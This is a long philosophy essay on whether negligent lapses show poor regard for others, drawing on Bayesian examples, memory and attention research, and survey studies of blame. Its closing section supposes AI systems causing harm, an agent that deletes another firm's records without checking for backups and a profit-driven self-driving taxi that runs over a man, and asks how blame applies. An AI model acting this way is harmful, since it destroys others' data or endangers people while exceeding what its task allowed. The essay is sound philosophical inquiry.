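The objection about fiat seems right. If every lapse in attention to others were a lack of regard, Lenny would have shown too little regard for his friend by stepping on his hand, and so would a driver who missed a child because she was having a stroke. To exclude the stroke case, we would have to ask why the driver failed to attend, and the reply was meant to make that question unnecessary.

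King's arguments don't affect a more modest version of the reply. To care about someone is partly to be disposed to think of her when a decision affects her, so the husband's long failure to do this may be part of his lack of concern as well as a sign of it. But a single omission doesn't amount to a disposition. King makes a similar point in a footnote, allowing that a person can count as callous because of a pattern of behaviour or because he was aware of the situation when he acted. Nate's single lapse has neither feature.

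### How much one lapse shows

Invented numbers help show how far King's point about evidence goes. Suppose 10% of drivers care too little about other people's safety, and these drivers lapse on 5% of their drives. The other 90% care enough and lapse on 1%. If we pick a driver at random, the probability that he cares too little is 10% before we know anything about him.

Now suppose we watch him drive once and he lapses. Out of 1,000 such drivers, 100 care too little, and 5 of them would lapse on a given drive. Of the 900 who care enough, 9 would. So 5 of the 14 lapses would be by drivers who care too little, and the probability that he is one of them rises from 10% to about 36%. The lapse is evidence that he cares too little, but it is still more likely that he cares enough.

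If he lapses on three drives out of three, the probability that he cares too little rises to about 93%. A driver who cares too little has a 1 in 8,000 chance of lapsing on all three, and a driver who cares enough has a 1 in a million chance. Among ten million drivers, of whom one million care too little, we would expect 125 of that million and 9 of the other nine million to lapse on all three drives. So 125 of the 134 drivers who lapse every time care too little.

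Finally, suppose we watch a hundred of his drives and he lapses on one. About 37% of drivers who care enough would have exactly this record, compared with only about 3% of those who care too little, since they lapse five times in a hundred drives on average. The probability that he cares too little therefore falls to about 1%.

| What we have seen | Probability that he cares too little |
|---|---|
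| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One lapse in one drive | 36% |
| Three lapses in three drives | 93% |
| One lapse in a hundred drives | 1% |
| Three lapses in a hundred drives | 20% |
| Five lapses in a hundred drives | 87% |

The record of one lapse in a hundred drives is the one that supports King. The lapse may be the same as the one we saw when we watched a single drive, with the same two seconds of inattention and the same child behind the car. Yet after the hundred drives, we should be more confident that the driver cares than we were before we saw him drive. If blaming him for negligence required us to infer poor regard from the lapse, we would have to stop once we learned about the other ninety-nine drives. But he was just as negligent on the one occasion, and most people who blame Nate would not stop blaming him if they heard that he had driven well until then.

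King goes too far if he means that one lapse is no evidence of how much someone cares. With no lapses in a hundred drives, the probability that the driver cares too little would have been about 0.2%, so the lapse multiplied it roughly fivefold. It is still small because each safe drive is slight evidence of adequate care, and about 39 safe drives are enough to cancel one lapse. The calculation also doesn't count against the central claim of the Quality-of-will view, which concerns what makes a person blameworthy, since a person may be blameworthy when nobody has good evidence of it. Roughly one in a hundred drivers with this record does care too little, and a defender of the view can say that he may well be to blame although we would be wrong to accuse him. But she has to give up the assumption that proving negligence usually also proves poor regard.

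Drivers who care too little would presumably have some lapses even if they cared enough, through tiredness or a bird at the window. If caring enough would cut their lapse rate from 5% to 1%, one in five of their lapses would have happened anyway. So after one lapse on one drive, the probability that poor regard caused it is about 29%, somewhat lower than the 36% probability that the driver has poor regard. Rosen requires a bad will to play a causal role in the lapse, so the 29% figure is the relevant one on his version of the view.

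All these results depend on the gap between the two lapse rates. If drivers who care too little lapsed on 2% of their drives, one lapse would raise the probability from 10% to just 18%. If drivers who care enough lapsed once in a thousand drives, one lapse would raise it to 85%. So it matters how much caring reduces lapses, and how often people who care lapse anyway. Psychologists have evidence on both.

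### Whether people remember what matters to them

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, such as buying bread on the way home. In *How important is importance for prospective memory*, Walter and Meier (2014) reviewed experiments that made such a task more important to some participants than to others, and concluded that importance typically improves performance. In an early study by Meacham and Singer, for example, people had to post the researcher a letter on eight different days over eight weeks. Those who expected money for each punctual letter were more likely to send them on time, and more of them reported using reminders. According to *The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory*, other researchers have also found effects of importance in everyday settings.

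An experiment by Kvavilashvili tested something closer to regard for another person. Participants had to remember to replace a telephone receiver that was off the hook. Half of them heard that the experimenter was expecting an important call, and very few of these forgot, whatever they did in the meantime. The others forgot much more often if they had spent the interval on something interesting. This supports the Quality-of-will view, since it suggests that concern for someone else's interests can protect an intention against distraction. On this evidence, a driver who misses something because a radio commercial distracts him may have been less concerned about other people.

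But the effect isn't universal. Walter and Meier report a study in which the promise of a treat or a few pennies didn't improve preschoolers' memory. In another, young adults remembered no better when told they would be doing the experimenter a favour, although older adults did. Importance also seems to matter more when the person has to search for the cue. Kliegel and colleagues asked participants to press a key whenever a target appeared while they were rating words. Stressing the importance of the key press made no difference when the target was a particular word, which participants would take in anyway as they read. It helped when the target was any word containing a *g* or a *q*, which they had to look out for. A driver who has to check a blind spot is also searching, so his concern for others should make more difference there than when a child is standing in plain view.

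Blondelle, Quaglino and colleagues (2024), in *I Won’t Forget to Do It If It’s Important*, tested a social motive and money, separately and together. Their 96 young adults saw four coloured rectangles and then a coloured word, and had to judge whether the word’s colour matched one of the rectangles. They also had to press a separate key whenever one of six memorised words appeared. A quarter of the participants got only these instructions. Another quarter also heard that remembering would produce important information for patients who would join the study later, another could earn ten euros, and the last quarter got both incentives.

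All three groups with an incentive remembered better than the group without one, but doing so slowed them down more on the colour task. The difference between the groups accounted for a modest 14% or so of the variation in how well people remembered. Part of the rest may come from how much individuals cared, and part from their attention and memory. Every participant could still say which key to press when the test ended, so those who had missed a word had not lost the instruction. It had failed to come to mind when they needed it, and the same thing happened to the father who drove to campus with his baby in the back seat.

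The participants' own ratings complicate the link with caring. The group without an incentive forgot most often, but its members reported that the memory task mattered to them at least as much as the other groups did. They rated it 4.25 on average on a five-point scale, while the other groups' averages ranged from 4.04 to 4.13. People who sincerely report the same degree of concern can therefore lapse at different rates. Blondelle and colleagues suggest that everyone was highly motivated to begin with.

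The size of the stakes matters too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *High Social Motivation Can Promote Time-Based Prospective Memory Performance*, had students compare letters on a screen and press a key after each minute, give or take five seconds. Some heard that the experimenter's graduation depended on how well they did. These students kept time better than a control group with no such motive. They also responded more slowly to the letters and checked the clock closer to the target time. Students who heard only that the experimenter was preparing for a later experiment did no better than the control group.

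This experiment has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues put the first 33 people to register in the control group, the next 33 in the low-stakes group and the last 33 in the high-stakes group, instead of assigning them at random. They also dropped the seven people who forgot the memory task completely, four of them from the control group, although complete forgetting is the kind most relevant to negligence.

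More generally, experimenters change a task's importance for only a few minutes, whereas regard for other people is a lasting feature of a person. The studies make it reasonable to assume that people who care less lapse more, but they don't show whether it is twice as often or ten times as often. They also show that attention is limited, so concern for some can lead to a lapse in attention to others, as it may have done for the mother in Hot Dog.

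### Missing what is in plain view

People paying close attention to one task can fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball. About half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers that looked for the same effect in medical settings. In one of them, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that twelve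 of them had looked directly at it. The radiologists were better at finding nodules than 25 people without medical training, all of whom missed the gorilla.

A radiologist might care a great deal about patients and have no reason to look for a gorilla, because a gorilla is no danger to a patient. A study by Williams and colleagues is more relevant because it used real medical findings. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three didn't report the breast mass and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes. It is hard to believe that two thirds of these radiologists didn't care about patients, so missing something serious is hardly evidence of not caring when most conscientious people would miss it too.

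People also miss dangers to themselves. In a simulated traffic stop, Simons and Schlosser left a gun in view on the car's dashboard. About 58% of the police trainees and a third of the experienced officers failed to notice it. Nobody would infer that they were indifferent to being shot, although the danger was simulated and they may have been less alert than on a real road.

*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes the experiment closest to Nate's case, by Pammer and colleagues. Participants saw photographs of roads, taken from inside a car, for a second and a half each and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Although all of them were looking for hazards, one in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half failed to report an adult or child standing beside it. If Nate glanced at his mirror for a second and missed a child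 standing on the sidewalk, his lapse was an ordinary one. Missing a running child would have been less ordinary, and so somewhat stronger evidence that he cared too little. If he never looked, the experiment doesn't support his defense.

People also notice less when their minds are busy. In one of the reviewed studies, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with a swab left near the edge of the picture. Of the 34 who only had to watch, 16 noticed the swab. Of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 did. There is no reason to think the counters cared less about patients. The meetings on Nate's mind may have had a similar effect, although nobody had told him to think about them.

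Hults and colleagues warn that many of these studies are small and don't make clear how the researchers decided that someone had noticed. Some studies used two unexpected objects, and a person who spots one may start looking for others. Hults and colleagues also distinguish objects that nobody expects from objects that are rare but known to be possible. In an analysis that combined 74 samples, tests of mental ability that predict performance on many attention tasks did little to predict who would notice something unexpected. But conscientiousness did predict how often airport baggage screeners missed items they were searching for.

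Conscientiousness isn't the same as regard for others, since someone can be careful and reliable mainly for the sake of his own career. But the result suggests that character has more influence on noticing when people know what to look for. Drivers know that children may be behind their cars, and parents know that there may be a child in the back seat. Failing to check for a familiar danger like these is therefore better evidence of someone's attitudes than failing to see something that no one would have thought of.

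### Slips and forgotten children

Amaya uses research on everyday slips to object to inferring attitudes from lapses. Randy, who forgot the groceries for his wife's party, may have cared about the party and just done what he always does on his usual route. Amaya thinks slips disprove many theorists' assumption that what a person does reveals what she most prefers, because a motive's influence on conduct at a given moment can differ from its strength. He calls inferring a guilty mind from such a slip "simply a bad inference."

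Whether we can infer from a lapse that someone cared too little depends on what else we know. Randy's missed turning looks the same whether or not the party mattered to him. Amaya usefully suggests distinguishing mistakes by whether the person would have to learn something new to act well or would need only a reminder of what they already know. If Randy remembers the groceries halfway home and turns round at once, his memory failed but his concern was intact. If he remembers and drives on because it is raining, his failure to get them is no longer a slip.

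The most studied fatal slip is leaving a child in a hot car. *An Analysis of Children Left Unattended in Parked Motor Vehicles in Brazil* reports 661 deaths of children from heatstroke in vehicles in the United States between 1998 and 2015, about 37 a year. No official database records that such a death took place in a vehicle, so all the studies rely at least partly on news reports. The total doesn't separate forgotten children from those left on purpose. Amaya says that about thirty toddlers a year die after being inadvertently left in the back seat, and notes that the deaths have continued despite the publicity.

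Adults who leave children in cars often do so knowingly. *Children left unattended in parked vehicles* covers 16 Italian cases from May 2011 to August 2012. The adult left the child on purpose in 12 of them and by mistake in 3, and the researchers couldn't tell in the remaining one. Some of the parents who did it on purpose had gone shopping, to a party or to play the slot machines. They may not have realised how fast a car heats up, but they had decided that the child could wait, and that decision is some evidence of their priorities. Two of the three mistakes were made by fathers who had gone to work, and both children died. The third was made by a school bus driver who left a three-year-old on the bus.

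Sixteen cases are too few to generalise from. A more serious problem is that the figures on deaths count the lapses that ended badly without recording how much the parents cared or how many indifferent parents never forgot a child. Even if indifferent parents forget far more often, most parents who forget could still be caring ones, because caring parents are so much more common. Suppose that one parent in a hundred cares too little about her child, and that such parents are ten times as likely as others to leave the child in the car by mistake. Learning that a parent did so would raise the probability that she cares too little from 1% to about 9%. However rare the lapse and however terrible its outcome, it is evidence of indifference only to the extent that it is rarer among parents who care.

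### Which patterns tell indifference from inattention

King relies on repeated lapses, and in the driving example they quickly become strong evidence that a driver cares too little. But the example left out drivers who care enough and are easily distracted. Suppose these make up another 10% of drivers and also lapse on 5% of their drives, while the remaining 80% lapse on 1%. After three lapses in three drives, the probability that the driver cares too little is now about 48% instead of 93%. Further lapses can never push it above 50%, because they are equally likely from a driver who is merely distractible. Repeated lapses can therefore show that something is wrong with a person's driving without showing whether she cares too little or is easily distracted.

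A lapse is better evidence of how much someone cares once he knows he is prone to it. Bernecker compares a man who forgets his partner's birthday for the first time with one who has often forgotten it. The second man has reason to know that he forgets birthdays, so we expect him to write them down, and he is more to blame if he doesn't. Someone with a poor memory who cares about his partner can buy a calendar, as the people in the postcard-style letter study used reminders when they had a reason to. If he forgets year after year and does nothing about it, his poor memory explains less and less. Defenders of the Awareness view can agree that he is to blame if he knew he ought to take precautions and didn't.

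A person's lapses may also affect some people's interests more than others'. Tiredness and a poor memory should damage her own plans about as often as other people's. Suppose a man has as many commitments to himself as to his wife, all equally easy to remember, and he forgets ten of them. If his forgetting had nothing to do with whom the commitments were to, the chance that all ten were to his wife would be less than one in a thousand. King's husband would look much less indifferent if he also kept missing his own dental appointments, and much more indifferent if he never forgot a game of golf. This kind of pattern therefore helps us judge whether the driver is uncaring or distractible, which repetition couldn't settle.

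Attention can be selective for innocent reasons, though. In laboratory tasks, people tracking black shapes are more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey object than a light grey one, and the reverse is true of people tracking white shapes. Hults and colleagues suggest that the radiologists missed the breast mass more often than the lymph nodes because it was outside the chest wall, where they weren't looking for nodules. If so, the difference reflects their task and isn't evidence of which illness they took more seriously. Selectivity is better evidence of how much someone cares when they overlook the same people at work, at home and on the road, since no single task can explain that.

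The remaining pattern is how a person responds when the stakes rise. Bernecker points out that we expect people to take more precautions when more depends on their remembering, and to check two or three times when someone could die. The experiments give some support to the idea that people who care become more careful. If a neighbour tells Nate that children walk past at this hour and he starts getting out to look, that is evidence that he cares. Changing nothing would be evidence against him. A person's response after a lapse is also evidence of how much they care. According to Bernecker, a forgetful man who sees no need to apologise to his partner shows disregard for how his actions affect her.

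A weak response to a small change in the stakes proves little about how much someone cares, since in the study by Zhou and colleagues, students in the low-stakes group did no better than those with no special motive. Nor can someone respond to a danger she doesn't know about. It is more revealing to compare how someone responds when the stakes rise for others with how she responds when they rise for herself. In the experiment by Blondelle and colleagues, the prospect of helping patients improved memory about as much as the prospect of ten euros. But a driver might ignore several warnings about children on the sidewalk, then check his mirrors every morning once his insurer threatens to raise his premium. He evidently could have been more careful all along, but the children's safety was not enough of a reason for him.

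## What people respond to when they blame the careless

Most people who blame Nate know nothing about his driving record. If the Quality-of-will view is right about ordinary blame, they are guessing from one lapse that he cares too little about others. If the Capacity view is right, they blame him, however much he cares, because he could easily have looked.

Philosophers on both sides say that ordinary judgment supports them. Clarke thinks that people commonly blame well-meaning agents like Ann, who missed the stop sign, and still find them blameworthy on reflection. The philosopher Chandra Sripada describes Mrs. Smith, who hears someone mention the date during a card game, doesn't remember that it is her grandson's birthday, and never calls him. Sripada finds it intuitive that she is not responsible for forgetting. Psychologists have tested what people say about such cases, mostly with short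 stories in online surveys.

### Whether people read disrespect into harm

Talbert, who defends the Quality-of-will view, accepts that people often blame the well-meaning and tentatively explains this as an error. In the passage that Clarke quotes, he suggests that we need to know how others regard us, and may be so alert to disrespect that we see it where there is none. We are prone to this mistake with harmful omissions, because harm often does come from disregard and it is often unclear why the omission occurred. In such cases, we assume a bad attitude unless something suggests otherwise. If Talbert is right, people who blame the father in Hot Car do so because they wrongly assume that he cares too little about his daughter.

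One way to test this is to tell people plainly that the person cared. Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) did so in three studies in *Responsibility for Forgetting*. In the first, 281 people read a version of the story of Randy, who forgets the groceries on his drive home. In this version, the groceries are ingredients for a friend's birthday cake, and a phone call just before he sets off distracts him. To vary how much he cared, the researchers described him as either wanting to get the ingredients or disliking the shop and not wanting to go. To vary his stress, they had the call bring either bad or good news about a promotion. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was his fault, that his wife could fairly blame him, and that he should feel guilty.

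In the second study, 399 people read why Randy did or didn't care about the cake, and in the worst phone call he now learned that he was losing his job. They also rated how much he cared about getting the ingredients. The ratings averaged about 5.8 out of 7 when the story said he cared and about 2 when it said he didn't, so participants had understood. In the third study, 387 people read that Randy forgot to submit a form he needed for a work trip. His brother had phoned to say either that he couldn't use a football ticket or that their father was in hospital with chest pain.

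| What Randy forgot | Participants | Variation in blame explained by care | Variation in blame explained by stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients (first study) | 281 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Ingredients (second study) | 399 | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| Travel form | 387 | 0.3% | 36.0% |

Each percentage is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other explains. Care made a small difference to blame in the first two studies and no detectable difference in the third. The average ratings matter more for Talbert's explanation, and Clarke reports that they were generally well above the midpoint of the scale even when Randy cared a great deal.

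Murray and colleagues infer that people hold others responsible for some of their forgetting, that stress is a partial excuse, and that care probably plays only a minimal role. They count this as evidence for capacitarian theories. Participants in the first two studies also rated Randy's mistake as fairly common, although some defenders of rival theories had dismissed such cases as too rare to matter.

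Murray and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write in the abstract that the level of care does not affect these judgments. Care had a statistically significant effect on nine of the eleven ratings across the three studies, including every rating of guilt, and they concede in the paper that the results do not confirm the hypothesis that care makes no difference.

The stories also vary how much Randy cares about an errand or a conference, which isn't the same as how much he cares about the people he lets down. In the second study, he thinks a birthday cake is very important, although the friend doesn't care about birthday cakes. In every version, the phone call distracts him. On Rosen's version of the Quality-of-will view, a lack of concern has to help cause the lapse, so someone who holds that view might blame Randy very little whether or not he cares. The small gap between the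 versions is therefore weak evidence against the claim that ordinary people think this way. It is better evidence that they blame him substantially when he cares.

The effect of stress doesn't clearly favour either side. Arpaly also counts grief as a partial excuse. Forgetting a form when your father is in hospital shows less about you than forgetting it over a football ticket. Murray and colleagues consider the objection that people treat stress as a sign of what Randy cares about, and reply that, if so, care should have explained more of the ratings. But stress could change how much a lapse shows about someone without changing how much he cares about the forgotten task.

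Still, Talbert's explanation looks incomplete at best. He offered it for cases in which people have no evidence of good will, but people still blame Randy when they have that evidence and can report it accurately. Clarke adds, following Nelkin and Rickless, that parents who blame themselves for a hot-car death presumably don't think they lacked love for the child. Talbert might answer that participants suspected Randy of taking his wife for granted, which nobody asked them about. This would explain some annoyance on the wife's behalf, but it is harder to apply to the grieving parents.

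### Whether people respond to control

Murray, Krasich and colleagues later tested more directly whether people blame a careless person because he could have paid attention. *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing* reports their four experiments, with 841 participants in total. They define mental control as the ability to keep one's thoughts on what one is doing, and they varied how much of it Randy had while keeping the subject of his thoughts the same. In one version of the grocery story, his mind wanders pleasantly over a performance review, a presentation and a talk with his supervisor, and he could easily bring it back. In the other, he worries about the same things and can't easily stop.

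Among 104 participants, average blame was 5.7 out of 7 for the Randy with more control and 4.5 for the Randy with less, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. In a version about the travel form, with 118 participants, the averages were 6.0 and 5.2, a medium difference of 0.58 standard deviations. Because both Randys are thinking about the same things, the gap is hard to explain by supposing that one had something more important on his mind.

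Another of these experiments described a father who leaves ice cream in a hot car or his youngest child in a shopping cart. The 363 participants blamed him more when they found it easier to imagine him remembering. How easily they could imagine this accounted for about 72% of the statistical link between how much control they thought he had and how much they blamed him. The result fits the Capacity view well, but the researchers measured these judgments without manipulating them, so people who already blamed the father may have found it easier to imagine him doing better.

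The team then tested whether people judge others by their own ability to pay attention. First, 256 people described three times they had failed to pay attention to something important, three times they had succeeded, or three trips to the grocery store. Those who recalled failures later blamed Randy slightly less, 5.2 against about 5.7 in the other two groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference disappears if the ratings of guilt and moral responsibility are averaged in with those of fault and blame. The exercise also no longer changes how much control participants think they have if the analysis includes people who failed the attention checks.

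A defender of the Quality-of-will view can also point out that participants in the grocery and travel-form experiments rated Randy's fault about a point higher than his moral responsibility. In the grocery story, for example, when he had more control over his thoughts, participants rated him 6.1 for fault and 4.7 for moral responsibility. People may say a lapse is someone's fault partly because he caused the trouble. But the ratings for moral responsibility were still above the midpoint, so this doesn't remove the disagreement.

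In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues asked 240 participants how much they blamed Randy, who burns a friend's birthday cake because his mind is elsewhere. They separately varied how much control he had that day and how forgetful he usually was. Average blame was about 5.1 if he could easily have brought his mind back and about 3.7 if he couldn't. Whether he was usually conscientious or forgetful made no significant difference.

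When a second group read about Randy's character but nothing about his control that day, forgetfulness again seemed not to affect blame. Further analysis suggested that it had two opposite effects. Participants thought a forgetful man had less control over his thoughts, which lowered blame, but they also blamed him more for a lapse that was typical of him. In a final study of 149 people, the extra blame was associated with a judgment that the lapse reflected the kind of person Randy was "deep down inside".

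This seems to support the idea that blame responds to what a lapse reveals, but the story describes Randy as forgetful, not selfish, and Irving and colleagues point out that people with genuine moral concern can still forget things. People seem to treat poor self-management as a fault in its own right, which neither the Quality-of-will view nor a view based only on present control predicts. This pattern is closer to Herstein's idea that a surgeon is more responsible for a slip when he is generally less reliable.

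Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, ran seven experiments with 6,181 people and found that people who attribute a failure to forgetting usually receive more blame for it. Participants thought such failures could and should have been prevented, and this belief statistically accounted for the extra blame. Forgetting did reduce blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. A capacitarian would expect both exceptions. The Quality-of-will view can explain the first, since trying to remember is good evidence of concern, but it can explain the second only if the impairment shows that the lapse had nothing to do with how much the person cared.

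Older and smaller studies support the same conclusion. In an experiment from *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, people judged a man who turned a door knob the wrong way. They blamed him about a fifth less if long habit had trained him to turn it that way, and about a fifth less if his mind was busy. According to *Judging Accidental Harm*, people condemn careless agents more than careful ones, especially when the agent could have prevented the harm.

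### Attitudes and outcomes

People also respond to attitudes. In *Unintended, but still blameworthy* (2016), Laurent and colleagues report two experiments on unintended harm, with 149 and 141 participants. Participants were angrier at the person who caused the harm, and thought her more negligent, if she knew what she was doing, knew of the risk, or wanted the outcome. Their anger helped to explain why they saw more negligence and wanted to punish her. Part of this finding is about recklessness, since some of the people they judged knew of the risk. The effect of desire supports Strawson's claim that we respond to the quality of other people's wills. It shows that bad attitudes increase blame, which nobody in this debate denies, but leaves open whether people excuse those who lack them.

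People also respond to how badly things turn out. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared harmful outcomes with neutral ones. Learning that harm had occurred led people to think it had been more probable, and so to judge the person more negligent and more culpable. Most of the philosophers' examples end in death or injury, so their readers may make the same mistake. Readers who know that a child was behind the car may overestimate how likely that was and conclude that Nate took a bigger risk than he did. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), outcomes affect blame and punishment in particular, while judgments of whether an act was wrong depend largely on mental states.

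Outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. In three studies reported in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman found that people punish negligence that harms no one, and punish it more than harm caused without negligence. So a driver who doesn't look and hits nothing still gets some blame, as King's definition of negligence suggests he should. The finding also counts against Talbert, because without harm there is less to set off the false alarm he describes.

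### Levy's evolutionary explanation

Levy's error theory predicts that people will blame Randy even when they accept that he cared, so the experiments that are a problem for Talbert's view aren't a problem for Levy's. Levy thinks humans evolved a disposition to blame because they depend on cooperation. A person can often gain by taking the benefits of cooperation without doing her share, and punishment makes such cheating less rewarding. On his account, blame identifies the people to punish, and someone who fails to do her share by accident is a poor target because the accident doesn't suggest that she will cheat in future.

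Levy concludes that we are committed to an implicit theory on which people are directly to blame for an act only if they believe it will cause harm or want it to. We can't observe beliefs and desires, and cheats conceal theirs, so we judge by conduct and consequences. An honest lapse can look like cheating and make us feel that someone is to blame, and the feeling may remain after we learn the truth. Levy thinks that blaming the person who lapsed is then a mistake by our own standards.

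Clarke makes two replies. First, he argues that detecting, punishing and blaming cheats are different things. A group that stops dealing with a cheat only to protect itself is not punishing him. People blame the dead, whom they cannot punish, and blame others for offences too minor to deserve punishment. Almost anyone may blame a wrongdoer, but only people in special positions may punish him. So even if punishment and blame both evolved, they need not follow the same rules.

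His second reply is that an evolved function has no moral authority. Nobody thinks celibacy is immoral because sex evolved for reproduction, or objects to handstands because hands did not evolve for walking. So even if blame evolved to deter cheats, it would not follow that blaming an honest but careless person is unfair. Levy can hardly disagree, since he thinks we should never blame anyone.

This second reply succeeds against any attempt to derive a rule about blame from evolution. But Levy's main claim is the narrower one that our verdicts about people like Ann are poor evidence because they conflict with standards we already hold. To support that, he needs evidence that we hold those standards, and the surveys suggest that we don't. If people thought only intended or foreseen harm deserved blame, they should accept "I forgot" as a good excuse whenever they believed it. Levy could say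 that people distrust it because cheats use it too. But in Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiments, the belief that the person could have prevented the failure accounted for the extra blame.

Blaming honest lapses may also be useful. Sarin and Cushman (2024), in *One thought too few*, argue that bad outcomes, inferences about character and earlier choices explain many cases of punishing negligence but not all of them. They suggest that punishing someone for forgetting also helps the right thought come to mind next time. If so, evolution could have favoured blaming people for carelessness itself, and such blame would not be an error by a mechanism for catching cheats. That would not make the blame deserved, for the reason Clarke gives.

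### What surveys can settle

These studies are fairly good evidence that many people don't think blame requires poor regard, but they can't show that those people are right. A majority could be wrong about blame, as majorities have been about slavery. If the Quality-of-will view is true, people who blame a caring father are making a moral mistake. Amaya also separates the two issues, arguing that even if negligence refutes the view that blame requires a conscious choice, people might still blame the careless for the wrong reasons or punish them too harshly.

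Murray and colleagues think the surveys should nevertheless constrain the theory. Both sides aim to explain the practice of holding people responsible, and several defenders of theories based on what a person cares about recommend those theories as fitting common sense. If common sense turns out to disagree, a defender can propose her theory as a revision of the practice, but she then gives up one of the theory's main attractions, while a rival theory fits the practice without revision.

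How serious a problem this is for her depends on why she held the view. If she relied on verdicts about people like Mrs. Smith, the problem is serious. If she has an independent argument about what resentment is, she can accept its conclusion and call the verdicts mistaken, as volitionists do when they use the regress argument against ordinary blame. Yet the regress argument also begins from a judgment about a case, namely that a woman is not at fault for serving arsenic that someone secretly put in her sugar bowl. Anyone who trusts that judgment and dismisses the one about Ann needs a reason for treating them differently.

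Research on outcomes gives a reason to put more weight on the judgment about the sugar bowl than on the one about Ann. A terrible result tends to increase blame, so this bias may explain a verdict that blames someone after a death, but it can't explain one that excuses her. This doesn't justify ignoring the judgment about Ann, because people also blame carelessness that did no harm, and because their blame varies with how easily the person could have done better, which capacitarians can defend as relevant.

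The surveys are a limited guide to the hardest cases. Their participants were mostly Americans recruited through paid websites, and the lapses involved cakes, missed buses and travel forms. Someone who agrees that a wife may blame her husband for forgetting the ingredients may not agree that a person deserves resentment or guilt for a death caused by forgetting. A quality-of-will theorist could grant that Randy deserves his wife's annoyance and still deny that the father in Hot Car deserves moral blame. But she would have to explain why a caring person can be to blame for forgetting a cake and not for forgetting a child.

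## What each view would look for in a careless AI system

The same disagreements apply to AI systems that act for people. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to free up space on a server. The agent deletes a folder of another firm's records without checking whether anyone has a backup, and nobody does. If an employee had done this, the firm would want to know whether he forgot to check or didn't care about other people's data, but it is less clear what the firm should want to know about a program.

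People easily confuse the question of whether an agent can deserve blame with the question of whether its carelessness is evidence of its values, meaning its stable dispositions to weigh outcomes. An agent that, across many tasks, gives another firm's loss less weight than its own success has values in this sense, whether or not it is conscious or could understand being blamed.

Whether an AI system can deserve blame is unsettled. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a system has free will if it can act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control its actions. Moral responsibility requires more, including a capacity for moral thought, so a system could have free will without being a candidate for blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that some failures of accountability cannot be fixed because AI systems lack capacities that accountability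 presupposes, and cannot be imprisoned or made to feel remorse.

We can study a system's values without settling any of this. Parents can tell that a two-year-old cares more about his own toys than about his sister's, long before it makes sense to resent him for breaking hers.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think that having values is enough to be open to one kind of blame. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and drives over him, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit, detects a man in the same position and does the same for the same reasons. They argue that if Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, Tesber's act shows that Tesber is ruthless too. They mean blame in the attributability sense, so the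 fitting response is to judge Tesber negatively and disapprove of what it did, without resentment or punishment. In a companion article, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the purposes of blaming people, such as protesting against what happened or starting a conversation with others about it.

The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because engineers give robots their goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though his history might make it unfair to punish him. Their reply seems right about attributability, but it leaves open whether an AI system could ever be accountable.

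### Whether care depends on whose interests are at stake

On the Quality-of-will view, the deleted folder counts against the agent only if too little regard for others explains the deletion. Altehenger and colleagues use Arpaly and Schroeder's version of the view, which is based on intrinsic desires, and argue that AI systems can have such desires on most theories of desire. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring about some result, Tesber desires profit. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Tesber desires profit if it learns from rewards and treats profit as a reward. If desires are dispositions to have feelings, it is unclear whether AI systems can have them, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties produce feelings.

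The reward theory is harder to apply to many current agents because developers usually train them with rewards and then stop the learning before release. It is unclear whether such an agent still has the desires that the rewards produced or only the resulting habits. Defining values as stable dispositions avoids this problem, since researchers can observe dispositions in either case.

Tesber detects the man and drives on, so it isn't careless. A careless taxi might miss him because it scans the road only for things that could slow it down. Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss such a taxi, but their account seems to extend to it. They require that the missing desire explain the conduct, and it isn't enough that the desire would have prevented the harm. If aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, the crops would not have failed, but nobody would explain a failed harvest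 by the aliens' absence. We do explain it by a lack of rain, because rain could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people. If a taxi with that desire would have scanned for people too, the lack of that desire explains why the careless taxi missed the man.

Ingram's jurors can only imagine a caring person in the defendant's position, but engineers could in principle build a caring taxi and count how often it fails to recognise the man. The comparison would be imperfect, since training a taxi to protect people might also make it better at recognising them.

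A simpler approach is to keep the system the same and change whose interests are at stake. The closest precedent is in research on fairness. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much concern a decision-maker has for one group relative to another, rather than on how each group fares. Unequal concern affects decision thresholds. For example, a lender that is less concerned about wrongly refusing one group than about wrongly refusing another will demand stronger evidence that members of the first group can repay.

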